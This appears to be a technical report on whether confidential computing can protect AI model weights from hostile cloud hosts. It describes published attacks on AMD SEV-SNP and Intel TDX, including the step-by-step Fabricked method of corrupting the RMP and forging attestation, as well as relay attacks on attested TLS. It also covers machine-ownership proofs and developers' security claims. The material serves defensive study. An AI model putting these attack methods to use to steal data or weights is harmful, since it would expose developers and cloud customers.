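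Zhang also advised operators to consider turning off multithreading, which runs two threads on one core, for CVMs whose integrity matters most. This removes the neighbouring thread the attack needs but reduces computing capacity.

### Fabricked: set-up writes that never arrive

SEV-SNP relies on a table in main memory called the Reverse Map Table (RMP). Each 4 KB page has an entry that records who owns the page and what they may do with it, and the hardware checks the entry when something tries to use the page. AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, fills in the table when SEV-SNP starts. Some entries cover the memory that holds the table itself, and if those entries are wrong, the host can rewrite all the others.

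SEV-SNP's start-up was already a known weak spot. *All Your Secrets Belong to Us* (Dohrmann, 2024) presented two firmware bugs that broke SEV-SNP. *RMPocalypse* (October 2025) broke SEV-SNP on every generation that supports it (Zen 3, 4 and 5) by exploiting the period before the RMP is in place, when it cannot protect itself.

In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde attacked the path that the security processor's writes take to memory. AMD's server processors consist of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric. Routing rules in the fabric determine whether a request goes to main memory or to a device such as a network card. The boot firmware sets the rules for devices because it is written for a particular motherboard. AMD tells customers not to trust this firmware, and nothing in SEV-SNP verifies it.

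The attack works as follows:

1. The host installs boot firmware that leaves out two calls to the security processor, including the one that locks the routing rules.
2. The hypervisor fills the memory reserved for the RMP with contents of its own choosing.
3. It adds a device rule that covers the RMP's addresses and leads to a place where no device responds.
4. It asks the security processor to start SEV-SNP. The fabric applies device rules to the security processor's requests before memory rules, so it discards the writes that should have set up the RMP.
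5. The security processor reports success. The hypervisor removes the extra rule and can now edit the RMP as it likes.

With control of the RMP, Schlüter and colleagues turned on debug mode in a CVM that had already passed attestation. The security processor would then decrypt the CVM's memory on request. The researchers changed the encrypted debug setting by trial and error, as the DDRop researchers did on Intel. In 1,006 runs this took 1.97 tries on average and 1.59 milliseconds. The CVM could detect neither the failed tries nor the successful one.

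They also forged attestation, much as DDRop does, by copying the encrypted software hash of a harmless CVM over that of a CVM running a different image, and this worked every time.

The researchers tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, because they had no suitable motherboard for older generations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD lists firmware updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5. The team told AMD about the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) on 3 August 2025, AMD acknowledged it on 14 August, and publication followed in April 2026.

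Some motherboards refuse boot firmware that their maker has not signed, so an intruder who has taken over a cloud company's hypervisor might be unable to carry out Fabricked. The cloud company itself could still do so, because large providers often design their own motherboards.

Schlüter and colleagues suggested that the security processor should check the lock, or set it, before starting SEV-SNP, and then recalculate which addresses belong to devices. AMD can make these changes in firmware. It is harder to change the fabric so that it no longer applies device rules first, and the researchers could not tell whether that would require a new generation of processors.

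### BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior

Researchers at ETH Zurich later found three more faults in how the security processor uses the fabric. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, describes the BreakFAST attack, which uses small components on the processor chip that manage functions such as power. The hypervisor can change the address at which each component responds, but the fabric blocks some of the hypervisor's writes to these components. AMD ranks requests from 0 (most trusted) to 7, with the security processor's requests at 0 and the hypervisor's at 7.

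The host gets around this by having the security processor write to the components instead. It runs its own CVM, remaps one of the components to an address inside that CVM's memory, and has the security processor write a chosen value there. The security processor handles the address as ordinary memory, but the fabric delivers the value to the component, with the highest privileges. One undocumented component, FASTREG, gives access to the network that carries settings for the whole chip. Through that network, the researchers switched off the SEV-SNP checks in the IOMMU, so that host-controlled devices could read and write CVM memory directly.

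BreakFAST worked on Zen 4 and Zen 5 with 100 percent accuracy, in 1 to 25 milliseconds. The firmware change proposed against Fabricked would probably not stop BreakFAST. That change protects the routing rules during start-up, but BreakFAST moves the on-chip components and uses requests that the security processor accepts while the server is running. Giersfeld and colleagues reported BreakFAST on 26 September 2025, less than two months after the Fabricked report, and AMD assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

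In Staleus, every request goes to the right address, so correct routing would not have prevented the attack. Normally, the security processor reads the newest data even if that data is still in the main processor's caches. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes how a hypervisor can change a setting so that the security processor reads only main memory. When the security processor then copies a CVM's page, it may copy an old version and lose the CVM's recent changes. The researchers used this to turn on debug mode in a CVM that had passed attestation, to inject code, and to bias Linux's random number generator.

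Mior also attacks the start-up of SEV-SNP. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (13 November 2026), the team again redirected the security processor's writes, this time to a graphics card's memory. The team believes that the processor reads the values back to check them. That check would have failed if the fabric had discarded the writes, but the card stored the values and returned them. The redirection left part of the real RMP uninitialised, including the entry that protects the RMP itself. *Mior* (2026) calls the technique "Device-as-Memory".

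The team then used debug mode to read and write a CVM's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they forged attestation reports. Both tests worked with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. Like Fabricked, Mior requires control of both the boot firmware and the hypervisor. The team tested it on one EPYC 9135 and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected. They describe the flaw as separate from Fabricked and unrelated to the earlier fix. The attack also worked on firmware from before that fix.

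*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, which the ETH Zurich team published in May 2026, attributes these faults to a common cause. AMD designed the fabric for servers whose owners trusted the boot firmware and the hypervisor. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted but left them able to configure much of the fabric, which the security processor still depends on to deliver its requests. The settings cover dozens of interacting components, too many to test exhaustively. The team has an interest in presenting its own discoveries as a new class of attack. But the overview listed only Fabricked and BreakFAST, and Staleus and Mior have since supported its argument.

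### Skyfall

Skyfall, published in the same week as Mior, exploits the processor's caches rather than the fabric. To find data quickly in its fastest cache, an AMD processor predicts where the data is from a short hash of the address, before checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose one that matches the hash of someone else's data. The processor then briefly works with the wrong data before it detects the mismatch.

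AMD had disclosed flaws of this type in July 2025 under the name Transient Scheduler Attacks and released fixes. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also calculates these hashes for physical addresses and for memory that only the processor uses, and that the fixes had gaps. For example, if a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, the processor leaves part of the CVM's saved state in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

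The team, from ETH Zurich and Google, recovered a disk-encryption key this way. To make this easier, they changed the test CVM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could use SEV-Step, a tool that advances a CVM in small steps, to stop at the right moment. Skyfall (CVE-2026-40671) is a much more limited way to read a CVM's memory than Mior, but a disk-encryption key serves the same purpose as the key to a weights file.

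### Is Intel's TDX any safer?

Researchers have published fewer software attacks on Intel's TDX than on AMD's equivalent, but that is weak evidence that TDX has fewer flaws. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to examine Intel's interconnect, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. For AMD, they could read the company's published source code. AMD's openness makes its flaws easier to find, both for attackers and for researchers who report them.

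TDX has no equivalent of AMD's security processor as the root of trust. Instead, software signed by Intel runs on the main processor and checks that the boot firmware has configured the server correctly. Staleus therefore does not apply to TDX, but it is an open question whether something like BreakFAST might.

Some attacks have worked on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. In 2024 ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Heckler, in which a malicious hypervisor injects interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task and handle another (SecurityWeek, *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks*). A confidential VM's response to an unexpected interrupt can change the values its programs are using, which let the researchers bypass a login and gain administrator rights. AMD attributed the problem to Linux's support for SEV-SNP, not to the processor (SC Media, *Novel Ahoi attacks could compromise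 confidential VMs*). Side channels are another shared concern, and AMD published a bulletin, *TDXRay* (2026), about a study of what Intel TDX leaks under real workloads.

Google and Intel have also reviewed TDX together. Their 2023 review found ten vulnerabilities, and a second review, covering TDX 1.5 and published in February 2026, found five. One of those five let a host switch a CVM into debug mode while moving it to another server. The host could then have read the CVM's memory, much as with Fabricked. Schlüter and colleagues note that a Google review of TDX considered malicious boot firmware and found no weakness there, though its reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code.

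These reviews count in Intel's favour, because they gave outsiders access that independent researchers lack and led to fixes. They also show that TDX contained flaws as serious as AMD's. Having fewer named attacks is not, on its own, a good reason for a developer to choose TDX.

### What the host could learn about weights

Nobody has reported stealing model weights with any of the attacks from CacheWarp to Skyfall. Schlüter and colleagues list no GPU in their test server for Fabricked, and the attacker in Mior used the graphics card as a tool. The other published results concern keys, passwords and access to memory in general. *HyperTheft*, which approximated small models from encrypted memory on AMD processors in 2024, is still the closest demonstration to weight theft. What follows is therefore inferred from how the attacks and confidential GPUs work.

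A host that can read all of a CVM's memory has several ways to get the weights.

A malicious host can copy the weights while the model loads, but a large model may pass through the confidential virtual machine (CVM) in pieces, so the host would have to keep reading until loading finishes. Taking the decryption key is much easier. The developer's software can erase the key after use, but that gives little protection if the host turns on debug mode before loading starts.

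The weights are still at risk once they are only in GPU memory. On Hopper GPUs, the host can record the encrypted weights as they pass through the staging buffer. If it later copies the session keys from the confidential virtual machine (CVM), it may be able to decrypt the recording, especially in Protected PCIe mode, where those keys never change while the CVM runs.

The host could also alter the program in the CVM so that it requests the weights back from the GPU. Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior all provide the write access needed to do this, and StackWarp achieves a similar result by running code in the CVM's kernel. The GPU's confidential mode would not prevent this, because the GPU is set up to accept requests from that CVM.

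Forged attestation may be the simplest method, since the host doesn't have to attack a running model. The host starts its own CVM with a real confidential GPU attached, forges the software hash and asks the key broker for the key. The CPU and GPU are both genuine and in the same machine, so even a broker that checks for GPU reports borrowed from another machine would not detect the forgery.

Skyfall and Heracles threaten model weights mainly because they could leak the decryption key. They are less useful for copying the weights directly, because terabytes of weights would take far longer to leak than a password.

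### What patches and version numbers can restore

AMD generally tells customers to install its fixes and check that they are present, and sometimes adds that a safe configuration already exists. In response to PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of encryption keys from power measurements, AMD argued that the researchers had found a new way to exploit known weaknesses and pointed to a supported SEV-SNP configuration.

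This defense is stronger against software attacks than against interposers. An SEV-SNP report includes separate security version numbers for the processor's microcode and for the SEV firmware that runs on the security processor. As in Intel's TCB recovery, the signing key depends on those numbers, so old firmware should not be able to sign as new firmware. Fabricked and Mior falsify the software hash, but neither is reported to falsify the version. A broker that requires the fixed version should therefore refuse a vulnerable machine, even if the rest of its report is forged.

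| Flaw | Made public | Fix | What a broker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | 15 January 2026 | Microcode, July and October 2025 | Microcode version, or that multithreading is off |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Firmware updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5 | SEV firmware version |
| BreakFAST | By May 2026 | See AMD's bulletin for the two CVEs | Any minimum version the bulletin gives |
| Staleus | Later in 2026 | See AMD's bulletin | Any minimum version the bulletin gives |
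| Mior | November 2026 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December | SEV firmware version |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November | Microcode version |

The check in the last column works only if AMD raised the security version when it released the fix, because otherwise patched and unpatched machines send the same number. A developer should take the minimum values from AMD's bulletins and confirm that an unpatched test machine fails the check. For StackWarp, a developer can instead check whether the CVM is allowed to run with multithreading. The CVM's owner decides this at launch, and Giersfeld and colleagues explain that the attestation report shows the choice.

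A correct version number does not guarantee that a CVM is running on up-to-date firmware. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) searched for attacks using a mathematical model of the design and found that a cloud provider could make a third party wrongly believe the firmware was current. The paper proposes small changes that would let outsiders detect when a provider has moved a CVM to a vulnerable machine. Until a developer knows that its platform prevents this attack, it is safer to forbid migration for any CVM that handles weights.

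The timing of fixes causes more trouble. When Mior became public, AMD had a fix for the SEV firmware but did not plan to give server makers the platform firmware until December. Customers have to get the BIOS update from their server's maker, so some could have been waiting well into 2027. A broker that required the fix immediately might have had few machines to run on.

The fixes also cover only the flaws that someone has reported. Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix, so a Zen 5 server with every update available on 11 August 2026 was probably still vulnerable to Mior, even though its attestation report would have been accurate and its version number the latest. Given the record since October 2025, another fault in the start-up code or the fabric would not be surprising. After each such disclosure, a developer would have to decide whether to encrypt the weights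 again under a new key, which helps only if nobody has copied them yet.

Normal disclosure practice gives the host an advantage. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers usually have to hear about a flaw before their customers do, because the providers install the patches, but in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. They told only AMD about Fabricked and left AMD to inform the others. A provider that learned of the flaw early could have protected its customers, or it could have read their memory for up to eight months before they knew there was anything to check.

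## Making sure the decryption key reaches the right machine, 2025 to 2026

A key broker could send the decryption key to the wrong machine even if the chips resisted every known attack. Someone has to combine the reports from the CPU and the GPU, tie them to an encrypted connection and find out who owns the machine at the other end. Chipmakers leave much of this work to the companies that build services on their chips, and those companies have made mistakes.

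### Attesting a CPU and a GPU together

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) reports how the Greek security company tried to attest a complete AI server. It used early-access machines on Google Cloud that combined Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, was supposed to assess the CVM and the GPU in one step, but compatibility problems kept that from working on Google Cloud. CENSUS therefore linked the two attestations by hand:

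1. The client sends the CVM a challenge.
2. The CVM creates a key pair and a certificate, and requests a TDX report that contains the challenge and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the report and compares its measurements with the expected values.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
5. Software in the CVM checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, has the GPU attested and returns the result, which the client verifies with NVIDIA's service.
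6. The client uploads its program and data over the same connection.

This chain depends almost entirely on the TDX report. In step 5, the software in the CVM generates the GPU's challenge, so the client has to trust that software to send it to the right GPU. TEE.fail later exploited a similar dependence by forging the CPU's report and using a GPU report from another computer.

The GPU's report also leaves out the NVIDIA driver, although it covers the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU. A malicious driver could interfere with the secure session between the CVM and the GPU, so CENSUS advises customers to verify the driver through the CPU's attestation, for example with a disk format that detects altered files. Keeping the driver current was also difficult. The deployment guide specified version 550, and version 565 crashed the CVM, so a customer who needed a fix from a newer version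 might have had to either go without it or risk crashes.

CENSUS could predict some of the CPU's measurements from its own copy of the software, but it did not calculate one called RTMR0 in advance because that value varies more. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explains why RTMR0 matters. When a CVM starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the CVM's operating system runs with access to the CVM's private memory. An attack called BadAML uses these programs to get into that memory. TDX firmware can record the tables in RTMR0, but according to the post, Google publishes no signed values to compare them with. Edgeless Systems reproduced BadAML on an AMD server, but this does not show that the attack works on Google Cloud.

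Two other pieces of software were hard to check. Google signs the first firmware that runs in the CVM but does not publish its source code, and Intel provided no way to rebuild its TDX module and compare the result. But CENSUS rebuilt the Intel enclave that signs TDX reports, and its copy matched Intel's.

Customers also have to trust Intel. CENSUS writes that Intel can derive the private half of each processor's Provisioning Certification Key and could therefore sign a false report that passes verification, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A more ordinary risk is that a customer accepts Intel Trust Authority's result without comparing it with the original report. CENSUS found a related bug and reported it to Intel.

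CENSUS concluded that attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. It tested a preview service in April 2025, so Google and Intel may have fixed some of these problems since.

### The relay attack on attested TLS

In the CENSUS set-up, the client compared certificates to make sure it was connected to the machine it had attested. Other products combine attestation and encryption in a protocol called attested TLS, but researchers found that an attacker could separate the two.

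TLS encrypts most internet connections. In the opening handshake, the client and server swap public values and derive a shared secret, from which they calculate their encryption keys. The server then signs a record of the exchange with the private key for its certificate. In attested TLS, the server also sends an attestation report during the handshake. It fills a free field in the report with data meant to link the report to that connection.

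Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe two ways to bypass that link. The first works when the field contains only a random number from the client. The attacker answers the client, opens a second connection to a genuine machine and passes the number on. The genuine machine returns a valid report containing that number, which the attacker forwards to the client. The client has verified the genuine machine but is encrypting its data to the attacker. The attacker does not need to steal a secret from any TEE.

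The second attack applies when the field contains the server's public key, and it requires the matching private key to sign the handshake. That key might leak through a software bug, or someone outside the CVM might have a copy because they supplied it. With the key, the attacker can run their own handshake with the client, sign it and present the genuine machine's report.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of filling the field. They report that all seven were insecure.

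| Contents of the field | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's AI service, in an earlier version |
| Separate random number for attestation | None listed |
| Early exporter (a value derived from the client's first message) | None listed |
| Server's public key | None listed |
| Attestation number and early exporter | None listed |
| Attestation number and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
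| Attestation number, public key and early exporter | An earlier draft standard for attested TLS |

None of these values depends on the secret that the client and server share. Sardar and colleagues propose including such a secret in the data the server signs, which would tie the report to the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake. But a later set of keys encrypts the client's data, and the researchers doubt that a report sent during the handshake can be tied to those keys.

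They recommend sending the report after the handshake instead, so that the server can include a value that both sides calculate from the established session. An attacker in the middle has separate sessions with the client and the genuine machine. These sessions produce different values, so a report made for one will not match the other. The drawback is that the connection opens before the client has checked the report. A key broker could address this by withholding the decryption key until the check succeeds.

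The slides for *Intra-handshake.fail* give a decryption key as an example of what a client might send over such a connection, so a broker could send the key to the weights to an attacker. But the formal analysis covers only connections in which the TEE is the server. In the key-release chain described earlier, the CVM contacts the broker, which makes the TEE the client, and the researchers make no claim about that arrangement. A developer who uses it should have it analysed separately.

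### How serious is it, and what did the developers do?

The researchers first reported the flaw to a vendor on 7 October 2025. CVE-2026-33697, published on 26 March 2026, covers Cocos AI, a platform where several parties can run computations on their combined data. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected.

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina admit in their reply, *TLS and TEEs*, that Cocos AI did not tie its reports to the TLS session. They argue that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the TEE, and for this attack they are right. They still planned to adopt the researchers' fix because they did not want security to depend on that one assumption. They also planned to look into sending reports after the handshake.

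| Developer or specification | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published advisories and planned a repair |
| Confidential Computing Consortium project | Archived the vulnerable code on 22 July |
| Draft standard for attested TLS | Authors withdrew it on 23 July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory on 29 July; still vulnerable, according to the researchers |
| Privasys | Moved to reports after the handshake on 4 September |
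| Meta | No advisory in the researchers' list; still vulnerable, according to them |

Sardar also counts Meta among the companies that acknowledged the results. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, the audit did not use formal methods, which suggests that an audit report alone is weak evidence that this kind of protocol is sound.

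CVE-2026-33697 has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, while Fabricked, which gave a malicious host access to a CVM's memory, scored 5.9. Sardar and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail has no score because Intel did not issue a CVE for it, and the attack on Cocos AI needs a private key from inside the CVM, which is the kind of secret that the other attacks extract. Their claim that the attack does not require physical access is better supported, since StackWarp, for example, recovered an RSA private key from an AMD CVM through software alone.

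Simpler mistakes may be more dangerous. Cocos AI replaces TLS's standard certificate check with its own, and Miladinovic and colleagues warn that a bug in that code could leave a connection unverified. In August 2026 Cocos AI disclosed two bugs in its verification, each with a score of 9.1. One let the client accept an AMD report whose free field was empty or missing. Such a report is not tied to any connection, so an attacker could presumably reuse one without stealing a key.

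Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, stresses that the flaw lies in how products link attestation to a connection, not in the hardware. That is accurate, though his company, Anjuna, sells an alternative. The flaw can still let an attacker obtain a developer's decryption key.

In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose TLSLatch, which may make it possible to repair existing services without rewriting them. It attests that the server's public value in the handshake came from inside the CVM, and blocks outgoing data until that check succeeds. The encryption keys depend on that value, so an attacker could not substitute their own.

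### Tying a machine to its owner

A perfectly bound connection can still lead to the wrong owner's machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes a separate "diversion" attack, which sends the client to a different server. Intel's version of attested TLS and a draft standard replace the server's usual certificate with an attestation report, so the client can check what the server is running but not whose server it is.

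*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically tamper with. It proposes that organisations endorse their own machines. It also claims to reduce relay attacks, but that claim assumes the server's private key leaks only through physical attacks. The software attacks on AMD's CVMs make that assumption doubtful.

In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" to mean evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. Both have ties to Flashbots, the company behind one of the two proposals they compare.

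The other proposal is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). When an operator installs a server, the server generates an identifier, and the operator signs a statement that this identifier belongs to its fleet. The hardware puts the identifier in every attestation report, so a verifier can look for a matching statement. The user has to trust Intel's hardware and the operator's inventory and guards. POE does not check the hypervisor.

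Flashbots' Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) combines the CPU's attestation with a report from a TPM that the operator vouches for. Some measurements appear in both, which ties the two reports to the same machine. Where the customer does not trust whoever runs the host software, DCEA also uses an Intel feature to verify the hypervisor. It measures how quickly the machine answers, because relaying the request through a distant computer would add delay. The user still has to trust the operator to keep the machine physically secure, and DCEA is harder to install than POE.

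The large cloud companies differ in what they already offer, according to the Ritual employee's post:

| Service | What the operator vouches for | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud CVMs | Its firmware, but not that the machine is Google's | Anyone with a suitable Intel server could run the same firmware at home |
| Microsoft Azure CVMs | That the CVM runs in Azure | The hardware report measures Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's operating system |
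| AWS Nitro | The software and the fact that AWS is running it | The customer trusts AWS for everything, and Nitro lacks the memory encryption of a TEE |

Google signs certificates for its CVMs' virtual TPMs, which Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach regard as partial evidence of origin. In their post, they mention reports that Google was working on a stronger link and note that Intel had not yet released tools for POE.

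All these approaches rely on the operator's records being correct. A dishonest operator could take an endorsed server out of the building, and its reports would still be accepted until the endorsement expired or someone updated the inventory. An endorsement also does not protect against an interposer such as DDRop inside an endorsed server.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on verifying Google's CVM firmware before she left for Apple, takes a more modest view of confidential computing. In remarks quoted in the post, she calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model and sees the technology as a way to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. If she is right, the developer mainly learns from a proof of location which company it is trusting.

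### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for controlling where weights can be decrypted. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a preview specification with a software kit and a public test suite. The standard is meant for developers whose customers want to run a model on servers the customers control. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said it "protects the model from the customer."

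The developer signs a list of conditions that a server must meet. A key broker then checks the server using CPU attestation and, where the developer requires it, GPU attestation. The broker encrypts the decryption key using another key that the attestation covers, so only the attested program can decrypt it.

An outside broker lets the developer withdraw access later, which CENSUS saw as its main advantage over a virtual TPM. A virtual TPM stores the key with the CVM and gives the developer no way to revoke it. However, a program may fail to start if it cannot reach the broker, and withdrawing access cannot recover a key or weights that the customer has already copied.

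OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. That is a sign of careful engineering, but it is unrelated to whether the chips resist attack.

The public demonstration shows much less, because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. They show that the program logic works, but a developer still has to test the actual servers.

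OPAQUE acknowledges that a valid signature does not show whether someone has stolen the signing key, and refers readers to the research on physical attacks. This limitation is especially serious here because the customer is the potential attacker and may own the building. The customer could open a server, extract its attestation key as in TEE.fail, and forge a report that meets all the developer's conditions. A statement of ownership would not help, because the customer would sign it.

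### Which measure stops which fault

The entries below follow from how each design works and are not test results.

| Measure | Relayed connection | Borrowed GPU report | Stolen attestation key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report after the handshake, tied to the session | Stops it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| TLSLatch | Should stop it | Does not stop it | Does not stop it |
| Intel POE | Does not stop a relay to an endorsed machine | Stops it if the forged CPU report comes from an unendorsed machine | Stops keys from unendorsed machines only |
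| DCEA | May expose it through timing or mismatched measurements | Same as POE | Should stop keys from unendorsed machines |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Should stop it, unless the program's receiving key leaks | Does not stop it if the attacker can forge the CPU report | Does not stop it |

To borrow a GPU report, as in TEE.fail, an attacker must first forge the CPU's report. A broker that also keeps a list of which GPU belongs with which CPU would make borrowing harder still.

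A developer could combine reports tied to the session with a list of endorsed machines in buildings it trusts. An attacker could still use keys stolen from those machines. With POE, the owner can reset a server so that it generates a new identifier, which invalidates the old endorsement and makes reports forged under the old identity useless. Because key theft is hard to detect, the owner would have to reset servers on a schedule.

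## What developers claim about weight security, and how a disclosure changes the claim

Since 2024, AI developers have mostly described confidential computing as something they want or are designing. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, makes the strongest claims about weight security.

### From a request to a design

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for research and investment in six security measures, starting with trusted computing for AI chips. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and would let weights "remain encrypted until they are staged and loaded on the GPU". It also wanted to encrypt weights for particular GPUs, so that only authorised parties' chips could decrypt them. OpenAI noted that the CPU versions of this technology had had vulnerabilities, and wrote that "we cannot expect GPU equivalents to be flawless".

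RAND likewise described confidential computing as "not production-ready" in mid-2024.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular), a security company, and Anthropic, sets out design principles for running a model on a cloud company's servers without letting the cloud company read it. The attacker in its threat model may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. A small program inside the TEE decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers queries. The program contains no secrets, so the developer and the cloud company can both inspect its source code. If each compiles the code and they get identical files, neither has added anything to the program.

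Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss three places to keep the decryption key:

- The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there can change the access policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company could do the same.
- A key service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly.
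- A key service inside the TEE keeps the key from ever leaving it, as RAND asks for at SL4 and SL5. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service might have to run without interruption in order not to lose the key.

For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Even an attacker with a forged attestation report could then get the key only while the service was online.

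Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the cloud company must guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for example by leaking its private key. The design therefore depends on one of the parties the developer is trying not to trust. Four months later, TEE.fail extracted such a key. The two companies had listed stolen attestation keys and physical attacks as risks, but wrote that some of the listed risks might be out of scope.

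They also distinguish two ways of getting weights to the GPU. In the H100's arrangement, the weights pass through the CVM in plaintext. In the stricter arrangement, the CPU passes on ciphertext that only the GPU can decrypt. The stricter arrangement is closer to what OpenAI asked for, and it should protect the weights from attacks on the CVM alone, such as Fabricked.

### Frameworks, promises and deployed controls

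Under the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, developers of the most capable models commit to stating which attackers their security should stop. The list must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. A developer therefore has some freedom to decide whether to include a hostile cloud company or a foreign intelligence service. In the United States, NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still a draft that analyses threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

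The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the company's security had to stop. It defined them as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. Read literally, this definition could include a cloud company's technicians, who are best placed to fit an interposer. Whether Anthropic meant to exclude them is disputed.

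OpenAI's promise for data centres abroad is more about its procedures than its hardware. OpenAI says nobody will get access "without our direct approval", and it reviews models before deployment because some may be too risky for some sites.

NVIDIA makes much stronger claims. In its guidance on confidential containers, it writes that "memory encryption prevents the host from accessing sensitive data, model weights, or inference payloads". In a design for running models on a customer's premises, it promises that "the model provider retains exclusive control of model weights and source code". Neither statement makes an exception for an attacker who opens the server, although Intel and AMD both make that exception.

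The controls OpenAI is known to have deployed are more conventional. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists time-limited access for researchers, separate networks and a rule that several people must approve changes to infrastructure. According to Babel's *FT*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, by July 2025 OpenAI also kept much of its technology on systems cut off from the internet, and blocked any internet connection from systems holding weights unless someone had specifically approved it. These measures can stop many thefts, but none keeps weights secret from someone who controls the server.

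Confidential computing for the developers' main services still seems to be mostly a plan. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, called running models privately in the cloud "an open area of exploration", though Tetali was discussing users' data, not weights. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch a private cloud service of this kind by mid-2027.

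A claim based on NVIDIA's confidential mode would also cover only part of Anthropic's servers. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

### The December 2026 report on OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

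The Financial Times also quoted critics by name. Brianna Rosen, who has examined how well the two companies protect themselves and used to work for the National Security Council, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen said better protection would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less employee access, all of which could slow the companies down. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with them. Rosen now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

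Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. ynet adds that the company said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted the use of its development computers. ynet reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond, while ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. OpenAI may have replied after the first version of the story.

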